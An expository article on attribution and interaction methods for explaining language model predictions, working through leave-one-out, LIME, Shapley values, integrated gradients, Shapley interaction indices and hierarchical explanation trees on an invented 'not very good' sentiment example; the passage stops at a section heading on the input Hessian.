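# Hierarchical explanations of language model predictions from second-order attribution

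## What word-level explanations leave out

A hierarchical explanation of a language model's prediction is a tree over the words of the input. Each node is a group of words with a number for how much that group contributed to the prediction, so a reader can follow the result from single words through phrases to the whole text. Researchers built most of these trees between 2018 and 2024 for text classifiers, models that give a text a label such as "favourable" or "unfavourable". Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the underlying analysis to large generative models.

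The numbers come from attribution, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input. First-order attribution, which many papers call saliency, gives one score to each word or token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit). Second-order attribution scores a pair of words or phrases by how much each one changes the other's effect.

First-order scores are often enough. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. Scores for single words in one post were enough to show that the classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. First-order methods are still being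 developed. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the log-probability of a reasoning model's response among the words of its prompt, with positive scores for words that support the response and negative scores for words that oppose it. First-order scores are inadequate when the effect of one word depends on another, which happens all the time in language.

### Masking and baselines

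Measuring a word's contribution means comparing the model's output with what it would have been without the word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, relate this to how people assign blame by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Masking a word simulates its absence by deleting or replacing it. The baseline is the reference input that represents absent information, such as a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length.

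Take an invented sentiment model and the review "not very good". Positive outputs are favourable and negative ones unfavourable. Each of the three words can be present or masked, which makes eight versions of the review:

| Words present | none | not | very | good | not very | not good | very good | not very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

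The word "good" is favourable by itself. "Very" has no effect alone but strengthens "good", and "not" makes "good" unfavourable. Below, $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present.

The example assumes that masking everything gives a neutral 0. With a real model, the choice of baseline changes the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a minimal case, the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. Integrated gradients, a method defined below, gives each input a score of ½ against the baseline (0, 0). Against the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores explain the same prediction correctly, each relative to its own baseline.

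For text, no replacement is obviously neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as an absence of information. The model in that paper was constantly given a special mask token during training, so the token is a meaningful baseline for it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also substitutes a mask token, and claims that this avoids out-of-distribution artefacts (effects of inputs unlike anything in the training data). That seems too broad as a general claim, since a mask token is a natural stand-in only for a model trained with it used that way. Liang and colleagues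 fill the masked positions with the end-of-sequence token. Language models are trained on that token, but presumably not on long runs of it in the middle of a prompt.

Without a correction, part of any masking-based score may be the model's reaction to the mask. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this kind of systematic skew missingness bias. They show a classifier that correctly found a tumour on a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view. They also tested for the bias in language by replacing words of medical questions with a placeholder string for the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To reduce the bias, they fit a linear correction to the model's outputs so that predictions on masked inputs agree with predictions on the intact ones. The correction reduced the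 bias across their image, language and tabular tests.

### Five ways to score a word

**Leave-one-out** is the simplest method. It masks one word, keeps all the others and records the change:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(\text{all words}) - f(\text{all words except } i)$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a version of this, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In the invented review, masking "not" raises the output from −0.4 to 0.9, so "not" scores −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3. "Very" scores −0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.1, and "good" scores −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2.

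**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It generates many masked versions of the text, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function of which words are present. Versions closer to the original count for more. With a constant term $w_0$, and with $z_i$ equal to 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not, the fit minimises

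$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is a distance from the original text $x$ (cosine distance, for text) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients $w_i$ are the word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with a nonzero score, to keep the explanation readable.

The width $\sigma$, a setting users rarely think about, determines whether "good" counts for or against the review. If all eight versions of "not very good" count equally, the scores are −0.70 for "not", 0.10 for "very" and 0.25 for "good". If $\sigma$ shrinks until only the full review and the three single-word deletions carry significant weight, the fit reproduces the leave-one-out scores and the score for "good" drops to −0.2.

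**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a text, imagine adding the words one at a time to an empty input. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the words could arrive. With $n$ words in a set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

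Three words can be added in six orders. "Good" comes first in two of them and raises the output by 0.6 each time. In one order it comes second, after "very", and raises the output by 0.9. In another it comes second, after "not", and lowers the output by 0.3. In the remaining two it comes last and lowers the output by 0.2 each time. These changes total 1.4, so the score for "good", their average over the six orders, is 0.23. The same procedure gives −0.72 for "not" and 0.08 for "very". Before rounding, the three scores add up to −0.4, which is the output for the full review minus the output for the empty one.

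Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that explain an output as a constant plus one number per word, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a word missing from the input scores zero, and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They also found the weights $\pi(z)$ with which a LIME-style regression returns exact Shapley values. The proof does not define "missing", so the baseline problem remains. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because $n$ words have $2^n$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, so for longer inputs programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

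**Gradient times input** avoids masking altogether. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly, and neural-network software computes it for all inputs in one backward pass. The method multiplies each input number by its gradient:

$$\text{GI}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient-times-input scores a word by multiplying each number in its embedding by the gradient with respect to that number, then adding up the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the local slope to estimate how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. This estimate fails where the model is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At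 $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, even though the input is responsible for the entire output.

**Integrated gradients**, their own method, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral well enough. The original paper argued that the method is the only one of its kind with a certain set of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it provides new sets of properties that do single the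 method out.

Gradients need outputs for words that are partly present, which the table of eight does not contain. The simplest way to fill the gaps is a polynomial in three dials $n$, $v$ and $g$ for "not", "very" and "good", each running from 0 (masked) to 1 (present):

$$f = -0.2\,n + 0.6\,g - 0.9\,ng + 0.3\,vg - 0.2\,nvg$$

Setting the polynomial's variables to 0 or 1 reproduces all eight outputs. On this polynomial, gradient times input gives exactly the leave-one-out scores, and integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives exactly the Shapley values.

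| Method | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out; gradient times input | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Shapley value; integrated gradients | −0.72 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.4 |

The matches depend on the polynomial being linear in each variable separately, which real networks are not. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. They consider preferring either result somewhat subjective.

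### Why the sign of "good" flips

Leave-one-out gives "good" a negative score, and the Shapley value gives it a positive one. Neither score is a mistake, since both methods used the same model, baseline and table of outputs. They differ in how they divide the polynomial's term $-0.9\,ng$, which belongs to "not" and "good" jointly. Leave-one-out assigns the full −0.9 to each word, which is also why its scores add up to far more than the output. The Shapley value assigns half to each, which is small enough to leave the score for "good" positive.

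The same thing happens with ordinary text. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so leave-one-out gives the word a negative score, while the Shapley value spreads the phrase's score over its two words. Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

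Even with a single agreed method, three word scores cannot show that "not" reverses "good". A second model that simply adds fixed amounts of −0.72 for "not", 0.08 for "very" and 0.23 for "good" (rounded here) would give the full review the same −0.4 and have the same Shapley values as the first. But in the second model, "good" adds 0.23 with or without "not". Word scores alone therefore cannot show whether a model handles negation or just subtracts a fixed amount for "not".

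Even the newest first-order methods hide joint effects in this way. Attention, the operation by which a transformer model combines information from different positions, multiplies a set of weights by a set of values. When masking changes both, part of the resulting change comes from the two changing together. The procedure of Liang and colleagues splits that part equally between the weights and the values, so the total is correct but the joint effect is not reported separately.

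### Interactions

An interaction is the effect of a pair of words minus the sum of their separate effects. "Not" alone gives −0.2 and "good" alone gives 0.6, for a sum of 0.4, but "not good" gives −0.5. The interaction between the two words when "very" is absent is therefore −0.9. The same subtraction gives 0.3 for "very" and "good" and 0 for "not" and "very". These values change somewhat when the third word is present, and interaction formulas differ mainly in how they average over such contexts.

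In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) say that two inputs interact to the extent that the strength of one input's influence on the output depends on the other input. They stress that interaction is a property of the model and is unrelated to correlation between the inputs. Two words can appear together in half of all reviews and still not interact.

An additive model, whose output is a constant plus a separate term for each word, has no interactions. Each word contributes the same amount whatever other words are present, so the output for a pair equals the sum of its parts and the subtraction leaves zero. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores coincide in an additive model for the same reason. If they disagree on the same set of masked outputs, some words must interact, but the disagreement does not show which ones.

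*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives a starker case with a network that computes exclusive-or. Its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. With the "both off" state as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the "both on" input the same scores as the "both off" input. The scores therefore don't show that two strong effects have cancelled in the "both on" input, whereas nothing has changed in the "both off" input.

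Two sentiment models disagreed about the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, called it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller convolutional network called it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". One example proves little about either type of model, but the interactions show that the convolutional network erred because it lacked a usable negation pattern, which a low score for "bad" would not have revealed.

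Li and colleagues had met the same limit when they examined a sentiment model's errors. They ranked words by how much removing them improved the model's predictions, and found "revelatory" near the top in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", along with "bonehead" in the very positive "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The word scores identified the words that contributed to the errors, but Li and colleagues had to read the sentences to explain why. "Revelatory" was part of a concession, and "smartest" reversed the meaning of "bonehead".

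### From pairs to a tree

A text of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of words, which is 3 for "not very good", 190 for a 20-word sentence and 19,900 for a 200-word page. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, count this growth among the main obstacles to using interaction scores, since the results become hard to interpret as texts get longer. A list of pairs also contains no phrases and omits effects that depend on three words together, such as the last term of the polynomial above.

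A tree that joins two groups at a time has only $2n-1$ nodes, 39 for the sentence of 20 words, and many of them are phrases that a reader would recognise. Here is one for the invented review. The score of each node is the output when only its words are present, which is the simplest of several possible node scores:

```
not very good   −0.4
├── not         −0.2
└── very good    0.9
    ├── very     0
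    └── good     0.6
```

At the bottom of the hierarchy, "good" is favourable. Adding "very" makes it more so, and joining "not" to "very good" changes the score from 0.9 to −0.4, so the reversal happens at the top join. The scores for "not" and "very good" add up to 0.7, but the whole phrase scores −0.4, so the interaction between them is −1.1, which none of the word scores contained.

The tree is compact because it leaves out most combinations of words. It does not include "not good", and could not if every group has to be an unbroken span of text, as the adjacency rule in many tree-building algorithms requires. A different tree over the same words would join "not" to "very" first, giving a phrase with a score of −0.2, and would not show that "very" strengthens "good". Choosing between these trees requires a rule, which can be based on second-order scores. For example, the algorithm in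 *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits one span in two, using interactions to decide where, until only single words remain. Tests are needed to determine whether the resulting tree matches the model's computation (faithfulness) or merely looks sensible to people (plausibility).

The literature uses "hierarchical" in a second sense, which has nothing to do with trees over text. Baniecki and colleagues call a set of second-order scores hierarchically efficient if the scores add up, word by word, to a first-order score:

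$$\phi_i = \varphi_{i \to i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi_{j \to i}$$

Here $\varphi_{i \to i}$ is the effect of word $i$ alone, and $\varphi_{j \to i}$ is the contribution of word $j$ to the score of word $i$. The hierarchy has two levels, with the word's score above and its components below. In the invented review, the Shapley value of "good" is 0.23. The effect of "good" alone is 0.6, so the other two words together contribute −0.37. Even without grouping any words into phrases, this breakdown recovers part of the information missing from the single score.

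The two senses are independent. In the tree above, the scores of the parts do not add up to the score of the whole, and the tree is meant to show that gap. Hierarchical efficiency, by contrast, requires an exact sum. Jin and colleagues even require trees to be non-additive, meaning that the score of a phrase should not simply be the sum of the scores of its words.

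## Measuring interactions by removing words

The subtraction that gave −0.9 for "not" and "good" has a general form. Take two words $i$ and $j$, keep a set $S$ of other words in the text, and mask the rest. The second difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

The part $f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{j\})$ is the effect of adding word $i$ when $j$ is present, and $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)$ is the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is absent. The second difference is therefore how much $j$ changes the effect of $i$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ in the formula gives the same number, so it cannot show which word affects the other. The directional scores in a later section are meant to show this.

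A positive second difference does not mean that the pair is favourable. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example of "bad" and "awful" in a negative review. Each word lowers the output, but whichever is added second lowers it by less because the other has already lowered it much of the way, so the interaction is positive.

In information theory, the same quantity is called the redundancy-synergy index. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used it to study how well a language model predicts a claim in a student essay from the premises that support it. For two premises, the index is an average second difference of log-probabilities, with whole premises in place of words. Over 325 claims it averaged −0.34 bits per token, and it was positive for 32% of them. Separate estimates gave 0.63 bits of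 redundancy (both premises supply the same information) and 0.32 bits of synergy (the premises are informative only together). A second difference is synergy minus redundancy, so it can be near zero even when both are substantial.

### Why the context changes the score

The second difference for "not" and "good" is −0.9 when "very" is masked. When "very" is present, it is −0.4 − (−0.2) − 0.9 + 0 = −1.1, because "very" strengthens "good" and there is more for "not" to reverse. The second difference for "very" and "good" falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when "not" is present, and the one for "not" and "very" falls from 0 to −0.2 when "good" is present. All three fall by 0.2 because the polynomial's last term, $-0.2\,nvg$, is nonzero only when all three words are present.

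The context can even reverse the sign of the second difference. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of three words are present and 0 otherwise. For any two of the words, the second difference is 1 when the third is absent, because neither word alone changes the output. It is −1 when the third is present, because either word is enough to raise the output to 1 and adding the other has no further effect.

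A pair of words in an $n$-word text has $2^{n-2}$ possible contexts, which is 262,144 for a 20-word sentence. A single score for the pair has to combine them.

### Two Shapley averages

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average over all contexts:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains the weights with a random process. The process joins the two words into one unit, adds the units to an empty text in random order, and takes the second difference in the context of the words added before the pair. With three words, the third is added before the pair half the time, so each context has a weight of ½. "Not" and "good" score (−0.9 − 1.1)/2 = −1.0, "very" and "good" score 0.2, and "not" and "very" score −0.1.

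Their own index, Shapley-Taylor, leaves the words unglued. It adds them singly in random order and takes the second difference in the context of the words that came before both members of the pair:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

With three words, the third comes before both of the others a third of the time, so the empty context has a weight of ⅔ and the full one ⅓. The resulting scores are −0.97, 0.23 and −0.07. Each word also has its own term, which is its effect when added to an empty text: −0.2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 0.6 for "good".

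The single-word terms add up to 0.4 and the pairs to −0.8, for a total of −0.4. Shapley-Taylor scores always add up to the total, a property called efficiency. The Shapley interaction index lacks this property. Its pair scores add up to −0.9 here, but the ordinary Shapley values of the three words already add up to −0.4 on their own. One way to correct the total is to subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each word in the pair. This leaves −0.17 for "not", 0.03 for "very" and 0.63 for "good", but "very" now has an effect of its own that it does not have in the model.

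Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the older Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. If $n$ words together change the output by 1, but only when all are present, the pairs' Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1, while their Shapley interaction scores add up to $n/2$. In the two-out-of-three model above, the older index gives every pair a score of zero, the average of 1 and −1, even though no word has an effect alone. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair ⅓.

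A drawback of Shapley-Taylor is that it relies heavily on nearly empty texts. In a 20-word sentence, the Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, 1/19 (about 5%). Shapley-Taylor gives 10% to the empty context and only about 0.5% to the context with all 18 other words, even though the latter is much closer to the model's actual input.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found both expected and unexpected interactions in a convolutional sentiment model. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. The model also scored "crisp" more strongly after an opening "A", apparently because the pair marked the start of a review. To keep the calculation feasible, they first selected influential words with integrated gradients, then computed exact interactions among them. This shortcut could drop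 words whose separate effects cancel, which an interaction score should find.

The formula also differs between papers, so their scores may not be directly comparable. In *MultiSHAP* (2025), which covers models that take both images and text, the Shapley interaction index has an extra factor of ½, so "not" and "good" would score −0.5. Halving makes sense when a table lists every pair twice, but that paper's table, with image patches along one side and words along the other, lists each pair once.

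### The full list, and the best short one

The Möbius transform avoids averaging by giving every group of words its own coefficient, from single words up to the whole text:

$$a(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} f(S), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T)$$

The formula on the left subtracts from a group's output everything that its smaller subgroups already account for. The formula on the right recovers the output for any group by adding the coefficients of all the groups that group contains. For the invented review, the coefficients are those in the earlier polynomial, such as −0.9 for "not" with "good" and −0.2 for all three words.

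The other scores divide the coefficients in this list in different ways. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among its words. Shapley-Taylor keeps the single-word coefficients unchanged and divides those of three or more words equally among the pairs they contain, so the three-word coefficient of −0.2 adds −0.067 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index adds −0.1 to each pair, which inflates the effect from −0.2 to a total of −0.3.

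In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the transform for a version of BERT, a pretrained transformer, on the review "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair had a strongly positive one. The coefficients added up to the model's output for the full review, 0.98, and masking "never" lowered it to −0.96. Computing all $2^n$ coefficients for an input of $n$ words takes $2^n$ runs of the model, but most coefficients are close to zero. For BERT models and inputs of about 20 words, a few thousand of the million or so coefficients reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important ones belonged to small groups of words. Methods for long inputs exploit this sparsity.

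If small groups matter most, a sensible short explanation is the one that best reproduces the outputs using only words and pairs. This is the faithful Shapley index of Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*. It chooses a score $e_T$ for each word and pair to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(f(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le 2} e_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

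and it must match the outputs for the empty and the full text exactly. With single words only, this is the regression of Lundberg and Lee, which returns Shapley values. The limit can also be higher than two, and the scores then change to suit the larger set of groups.

On "not very good", the best fit gives the pairs −1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, and the words −0.17, 0.03 and 0.63. These scores match the repaired Shapley interaction scores from above, but the match is a coincidence that doesn't hold for texts of four or more words. The fit misses each of the six partial versions of the review by 0.033. The Shapley-Taylor scores reproduce the single words exactly but miss each two-word version by 0.067, so their total squared error is twice as large. It would be a mistake to read the 0.03 for "very" as the effect of that word alone, because the best fit compromises between all the partial versions.

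Linearity, symmetry, efficiency and a zero score for words that do nothing uniquely determine the Shapley value. For pairs, they leave many candidates, so each index adds a further condition. Tsai and colleagues consider a good fit the most natural one. Their example is a task for 11 people in which nobody achieves anything alone, each member of a larger group contributes 1, and friction between each pair of members reduces the group's total by 0.1. The faithful index gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to generate the totals. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 per person and a positive 0.1 per pair, because it scores people only by what they do alone. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. The example favours an index that reflects behaviour in large groups, but this also suits text classifiers, whose behaviour on whole sentences is usually more interesting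 than their behaviour on isolated words.

### Two contexts instead of all of them

Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, looks only at the two extremes, the context with every other word present and the one with every other word masked. It squares the two second differences and averages them:

$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Delta_{ij}(N \setminus \{i,j\})^2 + \Delta_{ij}(\varnothing)^2\bigr]$$

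The score for "not" and "good" is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01, compared with 0.05 for "very" and "good" and 0.02 for "not" and "very". Squaring loses the sign but stops positive and negative values from cancelling, so the two-out-of-three model has a score of 1 for every pair. Many runs are shared between pairs, so a 20-word sentence needs 422 runs, whereas running all its masked versions would take 1,048,576.

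The shortcut assumes that mixing words with blanks produces no special effect of its own, because a blank is meaningless. Tsang and colleagues give the example of "bad terrible _ horrible", a version of the text "bad terrible awful horrible movie". They tested whether adding contexts would change the result for BERT. The strongest pairs changed a great deal when they added the blank context to the full one, and much less when they added a third, random context. Some of that stability is automatic, because each new context counts for less in the average. The large first change is more informative, because it shows that the words that interact in a real sentence are often different from those that interact when the rest of the text is blank.

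In a test on four artificial functions of 40 inputs with known interactions, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on every function, while both Shapley indices did no better than chance on three. The functions were designed around Archipelago's two contexts, so its perfect result is unsurprising. Some of the functions also contained effects that appear only when 20 inputs take particular values at once, which an index estimated from a sample of contexts can easily miss.

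### How much one score changes when another group goes

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, start from first-order scores. Choose any attribution method $A$ and score a group of words $c_i$. Remove another group $c_j$ and score $c_i$ again. The more the score changes, the stronger the interaction. Their measure adds up the changes in both directions (the printed formula has a slip in its indices, corrected here):

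$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\bigr|$$

where $A^{-c_j}(c_i)$ is the score of $c_i$ after the removal of $c_j$. They prove that with leave-one-out this comes down to the second difference. The leave-one-out score of $c_i$ in the full text is $f(N) - f(N \setminus c_i)$. Without $c_j$, it is $f(N \setminus c_j) - f(N \setminus (c_i \cup c_j))$. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

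$$f(N) - f(N \setminus c_i) - f(N \setminus c_j) + f(N \setminus (c_i \cup c_j))$$

which is the second difference between the two groups with all other words present. Exchanging $c_i$ and $c_j$ does not alter it, so the two terms of the measure are equal, and the measure is twice the absolute second difference. In the review, "good" has a leave-one-out score of −0.2, which becomes 0.9 when "not" is gone. The change is 1.1 in size, and the interaction score is 2.2.

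Ju and colleagues present this as proof that their measure includes the interaction score of HEDGE, the tree-building algorithm in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. This claim is too strong because the proof covers only one context, while HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index, which averages second differences over many. A closer link between the two ideas is that, as Dhamdhere and colleagues note, the Shapley interaction index for a pair equals the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For "good", these values are −0.25 with "not" and 0.75 without it, which gives the −1.0 found earlier.

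The absolute value affects which groups the search joins first. The algorithm of Ju and colleagues joins the two groups with the largest score, so if scores were signed, "not" and "good", at −1.1, would come last. They object that a signed score ignores pairs whose members reduce each other's attributions, as happens in negation.

| Score on "not very good" | not, good | very, good | not, very |
|---|---|---|---|
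| Second difference, third word masked | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second difference, third word present | −1.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Shapley interaction; faithful Shapley | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.97 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Archipelago (squared) | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Change in leave-one-out score | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every method gives "not" and "good" the strongest interaction, but the second strongest pair depends on the method. The change in leave-one-out score ranks "not" with "very" above "very" with "good", because it measures interactions only in the full review, where "not" cancels most of what "very" adds to "good". An algorithm that had to choose between neighbouring words would build a different tree with this score than with the Shapley interaction index.

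### What masked text does to the scores

All these scores depend on the model's outputs for texts that nobody would write. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word to explain a prediction leaves only a mask token, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that input. This training included no such input, so the output reflects the model's random starting weights and training settings more than anything it learned about sentiment.

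A single output of this kind can affect every pair. If the invented model gave 0.1 instead of 0 for the fully masked review, the second difference in the empty context would rise by 0.1 for all three pairs. The Shapley-Taylor score of "not" and "very" would rise from −0.07 to 0, and that of "very" and "good" from 0.23 to 0.3. Ju and colleagues' measure would not change, because with three words it never uses the fully masked review.

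If each additional masked word lowers the output by the same amount, the second difference cancels this distortion. If the effect levels off or comes all at once, it leaves a remainder that looks like an interaction between words that don't interact. Sridhar and colleagues found that the skew from masking depends strongly on the fraction of the input that is masked, and they recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction. Their finding also weakens Archipelago's assumption that blanks are neutral.

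The type of mask matters too. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the inputs of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using five different methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or blocked the model's attention to the missing positions. With BERT on movie reviews, replacing tokens with zero embeddings reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using a mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, though it seems the most natural approach.

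Published interaction scores use different masks. Dhamdhere and colleagues used zero embeddings for sentiment, HEDGE uses padding tokens, and Tsang and colleagues used an underscore. Goodall and colleagues left premises out, which suits separate sentences better than words in the middle of one. Two papers' scores may therefore differ because of the mask rather than the formula. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) criticizes most earlier work for comparing baselines without offering a principle for choosing one, and proposes learning the baseline values instead.

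Hase and colleagues prefer to change the model. They added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average on ordinary text and rose by up to 22.9 points on masked text, and the type of mask then made almost no difference. This is the most convincing remedy of those tested, but only people who can train the model can use it, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, not the original.

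### Considering only the neighbours

The number of model runs needed for exact scores doubles with every added word. Ju and colleagues avoid this by using one context per pair, and they estimate about $3n^2$ runs for a whole tree, or roughly half that if the program stores outputs for reuse. HEDGE keeps the Shapley average but considers only $m$ neighbouring spans when it scores two spans of text. It applies the interaction formula to this set, with the size of the set in place of $n$. The experiments used $m = 2$. A pair with two neighbours has four contexts and needs 16 outputs, however long the text is.

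The paper assumes that a word or phrase usually interacts strongly with its neighbours. This assumption restricts which surrounding words can influence a pair's score, unlike the adjacency rule, which restricts the groups in the tree. As written, the formula keeps everything outside the neighbourhood masked. In "I would not call this film very good", a narrow neighbourhood around "very" and "good" leaves out "not", so the score cannot reflect the negation. The paper reports that a larger $m$ improves the results further but requires more computation.

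Words can interact even when they are far apart. Tsang and colleagues found that some of the strongest pairs in BERT's sentiment predictions were widely separated in the sentence. Ju and colleagues give an example about a buffet, from a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The important combination was "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. They also point out that a transformer's attention relates all positions in parallel, so its basic operation doesn't favour adjacent words. The assumption that interacting words are neighbours is most plausible for short reviews, where a negation and the word it reverses tend to be close together, and least plausible for tasks that compare two passages.

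## Measuring interactions with second derivatives

Deleting a word is a large change to a text. Gradient methods make tiny changes instead. They turn two of the model's inputs down slightly and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. As Tsang and colleagues explain, the second difference over two small steps $h_i$ and $h_j$, divided by the product of the steps, approximates the mixed second derivative:

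$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x_i, x_j) - f(x_i - h_i,\, x_j) - f(x_i,\, x_j - h_j) + f(x_i - h_i,\, x_j - h_j)}{h_i h_j}$$

The mixed second derivative for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the rate at which the slope for input $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. In an additive model, the slope for one input doesn't depend on any other input, so every mixed second derivative is zero.

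### The input Hessian

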